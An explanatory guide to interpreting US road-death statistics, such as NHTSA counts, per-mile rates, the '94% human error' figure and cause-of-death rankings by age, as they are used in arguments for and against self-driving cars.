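# How to read road-death statistics in arguments about self-driving cars

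## What the main road-death figures measure

Road-death statistics include counts of people killed in traffic crashes and rates of those deaths relative to population or the amount of driving. The United States recorded nearly 37,000 deaths for 2025. Advocates of self-driving cars use these statistics to argue that the technology would save lives, and critics use many of the same numbers to dispute that. The figures used most in these arguments are the yearly total, the rank of road crashes among causes of death at a given age, deaths per person, and deaths per mile. They come from different sources and use different definitions of a road death, so two correct figures for the same year can differ by thousands of deaths.

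### The federal count

The main American source is the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a census of fatal crashes with data back to 1975. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, runs it. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) defines a fatal crash as one that involves a motor vehicle on a road customarily open to the public and results in a death within 30 days. The total therefore excludes people who die in hospital six weeks after a collision and people killed by a car in a private driveway.

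The national total includes people who were not in cars. Of the 39,254 people who died in 2024, 22,713 were travelling in cars, SUVs, pickups or vans, 7,080 were pedestrians, 6,228 were motorcyclists and 1,103 were cyclists. The total excludes Puerto Rico, where another 288 people died.

NHTSA's death figure is a full count, but its figures for the same year of 2.42 million people injured and 6.18 million police-reported crashes are estimates from a sample of police reports. The 39,254 deaths happened in 36,297 fatal crashes, since some crashes killed more than one person. Crashed-vehicle rates divide the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven, so a two-car crash counts twice.

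A complete census takes more than a year to compile, so NHTSA publishes projections in the meantime. Its statisticians use two faster sources, monthly death counts from the states and an early-notification system. They model how these sources have tracked the census in the past, by region and month, to predict the census count. An annual file with the actual count replaces the projection about a year later, and a final file follows a year after that. The revisions are usually small. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* (2025) projected 39,345 deaths for 2024, 91 more than the later count. The 2023 figure rose from 40,901 in the annual file to 41,025 in the final one.

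The figures for 2025 are so far only projections. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths, 6.7% fewer than in 2024. The estimated rate fell from 1.19 to 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the second lowest on record after 1.08 in 2014. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), published in July, repeats both estimates, which the agency expects to revise in early 2027.

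The newest estimate, from NHTSA's 10 November press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 deaths in January to June 2026, at a rate of 1.02, down from 17,175 and 1.05 a year earlier. Doubling the half-year figure would give too low a total for 2026, because more people die on American roads in the second half of the year. In 2025, 17,175 people died in the first half and 19,465 in the second. If the second half of 2026 matched the second half of 2025, the year's total would be about 36,200.

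### Death certificates and cause-of-death tables

Tables of the leading causes of death come from a separate system based on death certificates. A doctor, medical examiner or coroner writes the cause of death on each certificate. The National Center for Health Statistics, a federal agency, gathers the certificates, assigns each death one underlying cause from a standard list of codes, and counts the deaths by cause and age. The rank of road crashes in a table depends partly on how its compiler groups the codes.

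The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, uses these certificates for its own road total, excluding intentional deaths. It counts deaths within a year of the crash, including those from crashes off public roads. Its figure for 2024 is 42,789, which is 3,535 (9%) more than NHTSA's. In the latest data, the council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 18,460 deaths for those six months, compared with NHTSA's estimate of 16,750.

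Neither organisation has made a mistake, but comparing one year from one series with the next year from the other is misleading. Comparing the council's 42,789 deaths for 2024 with NHTSA's 36,640 for 2025 would show a fall of 14%, more than twice the fall in NHTSA's own series.

### How anyone knows the miles

Vehicle miles travelled (VMT) is the total distance that all vehicles drive in a place and period, regardless of how many people are inside. A bus that carries forty people for a mile adds one vehicle mile, and so does an empty robotaxi that drives a mile.

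The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) estimates total vehicle miles from traffic counts, not odometer readings. It multiplies the average number of vehicles a day on each section of road by the section's length, then adds up the results. A two-mile section that carries 10,000 vehicles a day adds 20,000 vehicle miles a day, or 7.3 million a year. Much of the input is itself an estimate. In an older explanation of the method, FHWA said that most states count traffic on a given section only periodically, for instance once every three years, and apply a growth factor to the last count in the years between.

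According to Safe Home Alabama's *National Traffic Volume Trends*, a state site's summary of the federal series, monthly travel figures are based on about 4,000 continuous counters across the country, which show how much traffic has changed since the same month a year before. Statisticians later adjust the results to the fuller road-by-road data, so the denominator of a death rate is revised after publication, as the numerator is. FHWA's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2025) put travel in February 2025 at 237.3 billion miles; by April 2026 NHTSA was using 238.7 billion for the same month. A change of about 0.6% would barely affect the second decimal of the national death rate.

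### One year in three forms

The quarterly mileage in NHTSA's 2025 estimate adds up to about 3,324 billion miles. Dividing 36,640 deaths by that distance gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death for every 91 million miles. The rate per person is deaths divided by the resident population, which was 341.8 million on 1 July 2025 according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). That gives 10.7 deaths per 100,000 people. The 2024 rate in the table uses the population of 340.0 million from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Growth in the U.S. Resident Population*.

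| Measure | 2024 | 2025 (early estimate) | The question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | 39,254 | 36,640 | How many people died? |
| Deaths per 100,000 residents | 11.5 | 10.7 | How likely was an average resident to die on the road that year? |
| Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 1.19 | 1.10 | How many deaths went with a given amount of driving? |

Statisticians call the denominator of a road-death rate the exposure, meaning the travel, time or population at risk. The choice of exposure matters because the rate per person depends on both how dangerous each mile of driving is and how many miles people drive. In 2025, American vehicles covered about 9,700 miles per resident. If that distance halved and each mile stayed equally dangerous, deaths per person would halve but deaths per mile would stay the same.

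The three measures can change by very different amounts, even within a year. Between 2019 and 2020, as the pandemic cut traffic, deaths rose by 7% while deaths per mile rose by 21%. Between 1975 and 2024, deaths fell by 12%, from 44,525 to 39,254, while deaths per 100 million miles fell by 64%, from 3.35 to 1.19. The rate fell further than the count because Americans now drive much more.

Any national rate also averages places with very different death rates. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico.

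### Driverless cars and driver assistance

"Self-driving" covers two kinds of product whose safety records should be judged separately. American regulators sort them using a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) adopts this scale.

At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it can handle both at once, but the human must stay fully and continuously engaged. These two levels are driver assistance, and Tesla's consumer cars are the best-known example. The regulator calls systems at Level 3 and above automated driving systems. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, with a human ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within set limits, such as a mapped area or certain weather, and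 anyone inside is a passenger. Level 5 would be the same without the limits.

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, runs Level 4 robotaxis. Companies also test Level 4 cars with a human supervisor at the wheel, so not every Level 4 car is driverless. Driverless miles are miles driven with no human driver in the car. Waymo calls them "rider-only", although many of these trips have no rider.

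A crash rate for driver assistance measures how the system and the human supervising it perform together. It leaves out crashes that the human prevented and includes those that happened because the human had stopped paying attention. A driverless crash rate measures a system operating without a human supervisor. NHTSA notes on its crash-data page that, under earlier rules, some companies reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

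### What companies must report

Most public data on crashes of automated cars in the United States come from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. It requires the companies it names (106 in May 2026) to report certain crashes on public roads. The order covers a crash only if the automated system was in use at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. The 30-second window is meant to include crashes in which the car hands control back to a human moments before impact.

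The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. Its demands are heavier for automated driving than for driver assistance:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
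| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report on this ground |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | Report the following month if the car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report |

The reporting rule applies whether or not the person who died or went to hospital was in the automated car. An allegation in a lawsuit or a news story is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company isn't sure of the facts. NHTSA accepts unverified reports because it wants early warning of possible defects.

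The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger explain in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that the order previously covered incidents with any physical contact. If another driver nudged a stationary robotaxi and did $300 of damage, the company had to file a report in May 2025 but not in July. A fall in reports after the change may therefore have nothing to do with better driving. The older files also need cleaning before incidents can be counted. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, and 977 separate incidents remained after they removed updates and duplicate filings. Their paper is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The 2025 version of the order reduced duplicates by letting one company report for all the companies involved, unless another has different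 information.

The order does not cover mileage. In spring 2026, NHTSA asked for public comment on renewing its data collection, and in its reply, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it declined to add fleet mileage. The agency wrote that the order is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison of the technologies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular case. It left the reporting rules unchanged and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

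NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving and 3,704 on driver assistance. These totals cannot show which technology is safer, because the reporting thresholds differ and neither total accounts for miles driven. To calculate a crash rate, a researcher must find the mileage elsewhere, and no national rule requires companies to publish it. Waymo does so voluntarily. By its own figures, which Teoh and colleagues use, its cars drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. Other operators of highly automated cars publish little or no mileage data, so nearly all careful comparisons with human drivers are about Waymo.

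### The order of checks

A claim that self-driving cars would or would not save lives can go wrong at six points. It helps to check them in order, because more mileage can't fix a comparison that counted the wrong thing.

1. **What is counted.** It may be deaths, fatal crashes, vehicles in crashes or every scrape. A common middle category is "serious injury or worse", meaning a crash in which police record at least one incapacitating or fatal injury.
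2. **Among whom.** A total for everyone on the road is a different figure from one for a single age group, for car occupants or for one country.
3. **Divided by what.** The denominator may be people or miles, and a bare total has none.
4. **Compared with which human drivers.** The human crash rate beside which a fleet's record stands is the benchmark, and it varies with the place and the type of road.
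5. **On how many miles.** Few miles leave a wide confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the observed count at a stated confidence, here 95%.
6. **Projected onto what future.** To get from a crash rate today to lives saved later, one has to assume how many cars will be automated, how soon, and whose driving they will replace.

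## Checking a claim built on total deaths

Many arguments for self-driving cars start with the number of people who die on the roads each year. In a widely discussed *New York Times* essay of December 2025, Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and health executive, wrote that more than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the year before, "more than homicide, plane crashes, and natural disasters combined". CleanTechnica's *Car Crashes Are A Public Health Crisis. Autonomous Cars Are The Cure* quotes the essay.

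The comparison is accurate. NHTSA counted 39,254 deaths for 2024, and homicides, by far the largest of the other three causes, have stayed well below that number even in bad years. But the comparison gives only the size of the problem, and would be just as true if self-driving cars didn't exist. Slotkin's evidence that they would help is Waymo's record over nearly 100 million driverless miles in four cities, where its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same roads. He makes his conclusion conditional on those results being "indicative of the broader future of autonomous vehicles".

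Slotkin acknowledges some of the limits. He objects that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and he concedes that robotaxis would do far less good if they mainly took riders from trains and buses, which are already very safe. His claim that crashes are the "No. 2 cause of death for children and young adults" is about rank and needs a separate check.

In an interview in NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he also gave the total as a daily figure, comparing the deaths to losing a plane full of people, "more than 100 lives", every day. That is right for 2024, when the federal count averaged 107 a day. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Slotkin (2026) put the number at about 115 for an average day in December 2025. That rate would add up to about 42,000 deaths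 a year, but NHTSA's estimate for 2025 averages only 100 a day. The higher figure fits either the National Safety Council's broader count (117 a day in 2024) or the federal count from earlier in the decade, and Slotkin doesn't say which he used.

The *Noema* essay compares those 115 deaths with a power cut in San Francisco on the same day, when Waymo's cars stopped at dark junctions and made the news, though none crashed and nobody was hurt. The essay's point is about what people notice, and it would still hold if the number were smaller. But comparing 115 deaths with none doesn't show who drives more safely. Americans drive about 91 million miles for each road death. Waymo has roughly 3,000 vehicles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, so each would have to drive about 30,000 miles to cover that distance in a day. Human drivers covering the fleet's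 actual distance that day would almost certainly have had no deaths either.

### The world total

Death totals are much larger when a campaigner counts the whole world instead of one country. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, a Second Thoughts blog post in favour of robotaxis, cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of 1.19 million road deaths a year. Divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, that is 2.26 deaths a minute, or eleven in just under five minutes. The title is therefore accurate for someone who takes five minutes to read the post. In the United States alone, at the 2025 rate, one person dies about every 14 minutes, so most five-minute periods pass without a road death.

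The post ends by saying that eleven Waymos could have saved the eleven people. The worldwide death count doesn't support that claim. WHO's 1.19 million is an estimate for 2021, when a little over 43,000 people died on American roads. Only about one in 28 of the deaths was in the United States, where nearly all the evidence on Waymo's safety comes from. The post also acknowledges that Waymo was still testing its cars on highways and in snow, and that it maps each new city before opening a service there.

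Eleven cars would also be far too few, because nobody knows in advance which cars will crash. The New Republic gives 285 million registered vehicles in the United States, or about 7,800 for every road death in 2025. At that average rate, even if self-driving cars prevented every death expected from their share of traffic, about 86,000 of them would have to drive for a year to prevent eleven deaths.

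Companies did the same with an older WHO figure of 1.25 million deaths a year. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019), an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, collects several examples. According to the article, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, predicted at the South by Southwest conference in 2018 that autonomous vehicles would reduce deaths worldwide by 1.25 million a year, the entire total. General Motors put the figure in a report that invited readers to imagine a world with no crashes. After a fatal crash in California, Tesla announced that its cars' current level of safety, applied worldwide, would save about 900,000 lives a year. Tesla was claiming this 72% reduction for cars with driver assistance, since no company sold a self-driving car at the time.

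Bailey and Erickson called the use of the 1.25 million figure an exaggeration because it assumes that roads and drivers everywhere resemble those in the few rich or fast-growing countries where companies develop the technology. Their main example is India, which has one of the highest road-death totals in the world. Many of its roads lack markings or are under repair, and the chairman of the country's largest carmaker doubted that any such technology would work where "nobody obeys any of the driving rules". Some of their technical detail is out of date, including the claim that the cars struggle wherever road markings are missing, but their objection to the arithmetic still holds. A company that multiplies a crash reduction measured in Phoenix by the world's deaths is assuming the same reduction everywhere else. Updating the total from 1.25 million to 1.19 million, a change of 5%, doesn't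 remove that assumption.

They also objected that the argument presents automation as the only way to reduce the total. American road deaths peaked in 1972 and then fell for decades, thanks to seat belts, airbags, better roads and campaigns against drunk driving. They favoured the "Safe System" approach, in which engineers design roads expecting people to make mistakes, for instance by replacing crossroads with roundabouts. Any deaths that roundabouts prevent should be subtracted from the number that robotaxis could prevent. Their suggestion that the rise in American deaths up to 2016 might be normal variation was less convincing, because deaths had reached 43,000 by 2021.

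### From a total to a number of lives

The number of deaths shows how much harm there is, and so how much attention the problem deserves. Estimating how much of that harm a technology could remove also requires knowing how much driving it would replace, where, and how much safer it would be there. Writers who leave these out tend to use the total in their place.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026) supports the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would replace differing state rules on autonomous vehicles with national ones. It asks readers to imagine "a law to save more than 30,000 American lives" a year. That figure equals 82% of all road deaths in 2025. The law could make it easier to operate self-driving cars, but it could save 30,000 lives a year only if those cars took over nearly all American driving. The New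 Republic counts fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in the country, or about one for every 71,000 registered vehicles.

Some of the deaths are also harder for self-driving cars to prevent. The 2024 total includes 6,228 motorcyclists. A robotaxi might avoid turning across a motorcyclist's path, but it can't help one who runs off the road with no other vehicle involved. When Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* that autonomous vehicles "will save more people than a cure for most cancers", she is describing a future in which they have replaced most human drivers. Her claim therefore depends on how strong the case is that this will happen.

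### Where the 94% comes from

To estimate how many road deaths are preventable, many advocates use the claim that 94% of crashes are due to human error. This figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a two-page summary of a survey the agency ran from July 2005 to December 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles, and NHTSA weighted this sample to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide.

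For each crash, the investigator normally recorded one "critical reason", which NHTSA defines as the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. It is often the last failure in a chain. Investigators assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 points), to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and it was unknown in the other 2%. Among the driver errors, 41% were failures to notice something, often through inattention, and 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Another 11% were failures of control, 7% were cases such as falling asleep, and the rest were other errors.

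Recording one reason per crash leaves out everything earlier in the chain of events. Suppose a driver with worn tyres takes an icy bend too fast, slides off the road and hits a tree. The critical reason would probably be the driver's decision about speed. Better tyres, salt on the road or a crash barrier might each have saved the driver's life, but none of them would appear in the 94%. According to the summary, the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. Investigators also didn't inspect the vehicles in detail, so the 2% for vehicles mostly reflects faults visible from outside.

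Different definitions produce different percentages. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2013) listed a 1980 British study that attributed 95% of crashes to driver error, pedestrian error or impairment, and a 2001 American study that found a driver's behaviour "caused or contributed to" 99%. It also noted that NHTSA officials were already quoting 93%, probably from the same survey, although the survey's main report does not contain that number.

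### How it became a forecast

Officials soon dropped the definition and widened the claim. In January 2016, while promoting autonomous vehicles, NHTSA's then head, Mark Rosekind, said that a "human mistake" was the "critical factor" in 94% of *fatal* crashes, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016). Elaine Chao, Transportation Secretary in the first Trump administration, wrote much the same in a 2017 federal guidance document, as Popular Science reported. The survey could not support this claim. There were fewer than 40,000 fatal crashes in each survey year, so they made up at most about 5% of the 2.19 million crashes the survey represented.

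By 2018, NHTSA was ignoring its own warning. Its web page *Automated Vehicles for Safety* based the technology's promise on "one critical and tragic fact", that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error. A ZDNet article, quoted in Mind Matters' *Would Selling Self-Driving Cars Sooner Save Lives?*, applied the same figure to deaths, saying that self-driving cars "could reduce traffic fatalities by up to 94 percent" by eliminating accidents that come from human error.

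That prediction assumes the cars make no mistakes of their own. Slotkin's *Noema* essay lists several by Waymo's cars: one drove into flood water in San Antonio, another sank into wet concrete, and several entered stretches of highway that were closed for construction. The 94% also isn't an upper limit, because an automated car might avoid some of the other 6%, for example by slowing down more than a person would on a slick road.

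Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety concluded that only about a third of crashes came from mistakes that automated cars would avoid simply by perceiving the road better and never being incapacitated, Automotive Fleet reported. To avoid the rest, companies would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. The estimate of a third describes a car that sees better than a person but otherwise drives like one, so it isn't the ceiling that critics sometimes take it to be. A car that keeps to the speed limit and leaves more room should do better. Crash data from real fleets is needed to measure how much better, because a survey of human drivers from 2005 to 2007 can't settle that.

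### Who objected, and who still uses it

Safety campaigners had been asking the government to drop the figure for years. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) contrasted NHTSA's own warning with how organisations were using the number. The most influential objection came in January 2022 from Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport disasters. In an Associated Press interview, published by TTNews as *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, she called NHTSA's continued use of the figure "dangerous" because it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including her colleagues at the Department of Transportation.

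NHTSA promised to change the wording, and according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), it removed the figure within days. In that interview, Homendy said that once the number was on NHTSA's automated-vehicle page, companies used it to claim, "Our car will just fix it." She accepted that road users' decisions cause some crashes, but gave no percentage of her own.

The agency has avoided that claim since. NHTSA's current page makes the milder point that with automated driving no person at the wheel can contribute to a crash, which is true by definition and predicts nothing. In January 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told a research conference that the vast majority of road deaths involve "poor driver decisions" (*Transportation Research Board*). He said that about half involve people without seat belts, about a third alcohol or drugs, and another third speeding. These groups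 overlap, and a missing seat belt makes a crash deadlier without causing it, so adding the figures doesn't give the share of deaths that automation would prevent. In March, Morrison said only that autonomous vehicles "could play a role" in reducing deaths (*National AV Safety Forum*). *USDOT's New Road Safety Strategy Focuses on Three Big Priorities*, in Roads & Bridges, reports that the department's 2026 strategy treats driver error as one part of the problem.

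The old figure is still used in Congress. Representative Bob Latta, a sponsor of the SELF DRIVE Act, announced the bill with a statement that 94% of the country's six million yearly crashes are "attributed to human error", citing NHTSA (Capitol Releases, *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Another statement that Capitol Releases republished, about the March forum, gives the same percentage for crashes "linked to human error". Readers in 2026 may well find an official citing the number, but NHTSA, which produced it, no longer puts it forward.

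### Counts of robotaxi crashes

Critics can also mislead by citing only a crash total. The total rises as a fleet drives more, even if its driving improves. Slotkin cited nearly 100 million Waymo miles in December 2025 and more than 220 million in July 2026. If a fleet had one crash per million miles over its first 100 million miles, then cut that rate by 30% over the next 120 million, its total would rise from 100 crashes to 184. A critic could truthfully report that crashes had risen by 84%, even though the fleet had become safer.

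In January 2022, TTNews reported that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had cited rising crashes among autonomous vehicles as one of the greater threats on the road. The rise alone could not show that, because companies were also running more cars. Slotkin, in a *Noema* essay, calls the federal crash count "a numerator with no denominator". In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a set of slides on crashes reported under the Standing General Order, NHTSA's Espeland (2026) also cautions that "no safety claims are being made".

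Many of the crashes in these tallies are also trivial. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of incidents involving Level 4 vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. A critic who compares the full tally with police-reported human crashes is therefore including minor scrapes for self-driving cars but mostly leaving them out for human drivers.

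By July 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had been involved in crashes that killed two people. According to Slotkin, one died after a driver going about 98 mph set off a seven-car pile-up that reached an empty Waymo. The other was a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by a driver who fled. Both count as deaths in crashes involving Waymo, but neither is evidence that its software drove badly.

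Tallies for Tesla concern driver assistance, so they also provide no evidence about cars without a driver. In remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published in February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited an NHTSA report linking Tesla's Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. She also cited safety advocates' count of 65 deaths. Thirteen fatal crashes are a good reason to look for a defect, but they don't show whether people using Autopilot crash more or less often than other drivers.

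Both sides compare self-driving cars to drug trials. Slotkin likens Waymo's results to a trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a critic who says regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with "so many deaths". But a drug trial compares deaths in two groups of known size. The critic counts deaths in only one group, doesn't state its size, and rejects the reply that human drivers might have caused the same deaths. Without that comparison, any treatment given to enough sick people would look lethal, because some of them would have died anyway.

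City totals can't settle the matter either. The New Republic points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, while Waymo was expanding there. It calls this a rise of 2.6%, but the rise was 0.4%. Deaths fell by one, to 27. The article grants that these numbers "aren't Waymo's fault". They also don't show that Waymo has failed to help, because human drivers still do most of the city's driving, and a small change in their crashes would hide any effect the robotaxis had.

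### The "record low" of 2025

A government can misuse a total as easily as a campaigner can. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, published on 1 April 2026, opens by saying that deaths "fell to record lows", but the line under its headline says that 2025 had the *second*-lowest fatality rate in recorded history.

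The 2025 count of 36,640 deaths was not a record low, since NHTSA's earlier publications give 36,096 for 2019 and 35,092 for 2015. NHTSA's later revisions are usually far too small to close the gap of more than 1,500 between 2015 and 2025. Morrison had told his January audience that "we're still seeing more fatalities than prior to the pandemic".

The 2025 rate was not a record low either. It was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.08 in 2014. Fewer people also died in 2014, because Americans drove less and the rate was slightly lower. The headline misreported the second-lowest rate as a record low number of deaths.

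An accurate headline would still have been good news. Deaths fell by 6.7% in a year when Americans drove 0.9% more, so less driving can't explain the drop. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy used better wording in August. His introduction to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026) gives the same estimate of 36,640 deaths and refers to "encouraging trends". The April release also credits the administration's work with the police, its removal of unqualified truck drivers and its efforts to make new cars cheaper. The national total can't show whether any of these made a difference, and deaths had already been falling since 2021.

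## Checking a claim about the leading cause of death at a given age

Road crashes kill people at much younger ages than heart disease or cancer, so advocates of self-driving cars often call them the leading cause of death within some age range, but the range varies by source. The World Health Organization's version covers ages 5 to 29 worldwide. For the United States, the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) still gives ages 8 to 34 on its web page *About Driving Risk*. Brad Templeton, an early advocate of self-driving cars, gave a wider range, "age 5 to 45", in *Drivers cost 1.7 million person-years every year in the USA* (2010). Slotkin makes a weaker claim in the essay that CleanTechnica quotes, calling crashes "the No. 2 cause of death for children and young adults".

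Each of these can be right for some data, because a ranking depends on the ages it covers, how its compiler groups the causes, and the year.

### Grouping the causes

The official American ranking of causes of death has no entry for road crashes. Tejada-Vera, Bastian and Curtin (2025), in *Deaths*, explain that the National Center for Health Statistics ranks 52 causes, chosen so that no death can fall under two. One of the 52 is "accidents (unintentional injuries)", which includes crashes, overdoses, falls and drownings, so none of these can be ranked separately. If crashes were, they would have come 13th in 2023. The report describes ranking as "to some extent, a subjective procedure".

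NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes as a Leading Cause of Death* (2020) explains that the agency prefers a list of 68 causes, which splits accidents by type but keeps all suicides together and all homicides together, whatever the weapon. Researchers who study gun deaths instead pool all firearm deaths, whether homicides, suicides or accidents.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes death counts that can be grouped in all three ways. The table below adds together the age-band counts in its *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024* and *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024*.

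| Cause, 2024 | Deaths at ages 1–24 | Deaths at ages 1–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 7,754 | 14,825 |
| Accidental poisoning, mostly overdoses | 3,544 | 17,243 |
| Suicide, all methods | 6,402 | 14,395 |
| Homicide, all methods | 5,463 | 10,340 |
| Firearms, all intents | at least 8,306 | at least 16,570 |
| All accidents, including crashes | 14,471 | 37,490 |

The firearm row is a minimum because CDC lists only the ten largest causes of injury death in each age group, which leaves out some rarer kinds of shooting. The rows also overlap, since gun suicides appear in two of them.

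Where crashes rank depends on the age range and how deaths are grouped, even when every death is counted correctly. At ages 1 to 24, crashes are the leading cause of death if suicide and homicide are each counted as one category, and the second if all gun deaths are grouped together. Extending the range to 34 adds an age group in which overdoses far outnumber crash deaths. Crashes then rank second under NHTSA's grouping and third if all gun deaths are grouped together.

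### How the range of ages shrank

NHTSA has also ranked crashes at each single year of age. The range at which they lead has become much smaller since the early 2000s:

| Year of data | Ages at which crashes were the leading cause |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 2, and 4 to 33 |
| 2004 | 2 to 34 |
| 2008–09 | 8 to 34 |
| 2012–14 | 16 to 24, and a few younger ages |
| 2016 | 10, 11, and 17 to 22 |
| 2017 | 3, 11, 12, and 17 to 21 |
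| 2022 | 4, 16, and 19 to 21 |

The first two rows come from the 2003 and 2007 editions of Subramanian's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes as a Leading Cause of Death*. The third comes from NICHD, which cites NHTSA, and the fourth from NHTSA's 2016 report of the same title. The series isn't perfectly consistent, because in 2015 NHTSA replaced the death-certificate count of crash deaths with its own slightly smaller count. That change is too small to explain why crashes are no longer the leading cause of death at any age from 22 to 34.

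A bigger reason is the rise in overdoses. Accidental poisoning killed 6,767 people aged 25 to 34 in 2010 and was already the leading cause of injury death in that age group, according to *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths by Age Group*. In 2023 it killed 20,097, while crashes killed 7,738, according to the CDC's table of the same name for that year. In 2024 overdose deaths fell by about a third, to 13,699, and crash deaths fell to 7,071. If overdose deaths kept falling at that pace, crashes would kill more people in this age group than overdoses by 2026, even if road deaths did not rise.

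So "8 to 34" was correct for 2008 and 2009 but has been out of date for more than a decade. "5 to 45" was wrong when Templeton wrote it, since none of NHTSA's ranges goes past 34. It would have been nearly right for all accidents, because preventable injuries are the leading cause of death in every age band from 1–4 to 35–44 in the National Safety Council's *All Leading Causes of Death*.

NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, published in June 2026, calls crashes the leading cause of death for people aged 15 to 24, but the ranking uses 2022 data. The claim still held in 2024 on NHTSA's grouping, with 6,732 crash deaths at those ages against 5,915 suicides and 4,759 homicides. Crashes can lead for the whole age band even though the single-age list for 2022 includes only four of those ten ages, because other causes peak at different ages.

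### When guns passed cars

In the best-known change in these rankings, firearms overtook crashes as the leading cause of death among American children and teenagers. The date depends on which ages are included. For ages 1 to 24, it happened in 2017, according to Manzar, Hoops and Bagdure (2023) in *Insight for pediatricians*. For ages 1 to 19, *Firearm screening in pediatric patients* puts it in 2020. *Race, Age, and Sex*, an article from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, gives 2019.

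The change also depends on pooling firearm deaths across intents. Pooled this way, they moved into first place in 2020 for everyone aged 1 to 19. When homicide and suicide are counted separately, crashes still led among teenagers that year, by four deaths. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2021*, crashes killed 2,730 people aged 13 to 19, homicide 2,726 and suicide 2,637. The order also differed by sex. Homicide killed more boys than crashes did (2,358 against 1,866), while crashes killed many more girls than either homicide or suicide.

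A wide age band can hide large differences between ages. The physician Jeremy Faust (2026), in *Will the Blue Wave bring firearm safety reform?*, ranked causes of death at each age from 2016 to 2025 and found that 13 was the youngest age at which firearms ranked first. There were enough firearm deaths at ages 13 to 19 to put firearms first for the whole band from 1 to 19. For a six-year-old, a crash is a more likely cause of death than a gun. In 2024, crashes killed 322 children aged 5 to 9, while gun homicides and accidents killed 88.

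Starting the age band at 1 also affects the ranking, because including infants would put birth defects above both guns and cars. Birth defects killed 4,891 children under 15 in 2024, of whom 4,061 were infants. The total is higher than the 4,603 firearm deaths at ages 1 to 19 that the Department of Justice's *Firearms are the leading cause of death for children and adolescents* reports for 2022.

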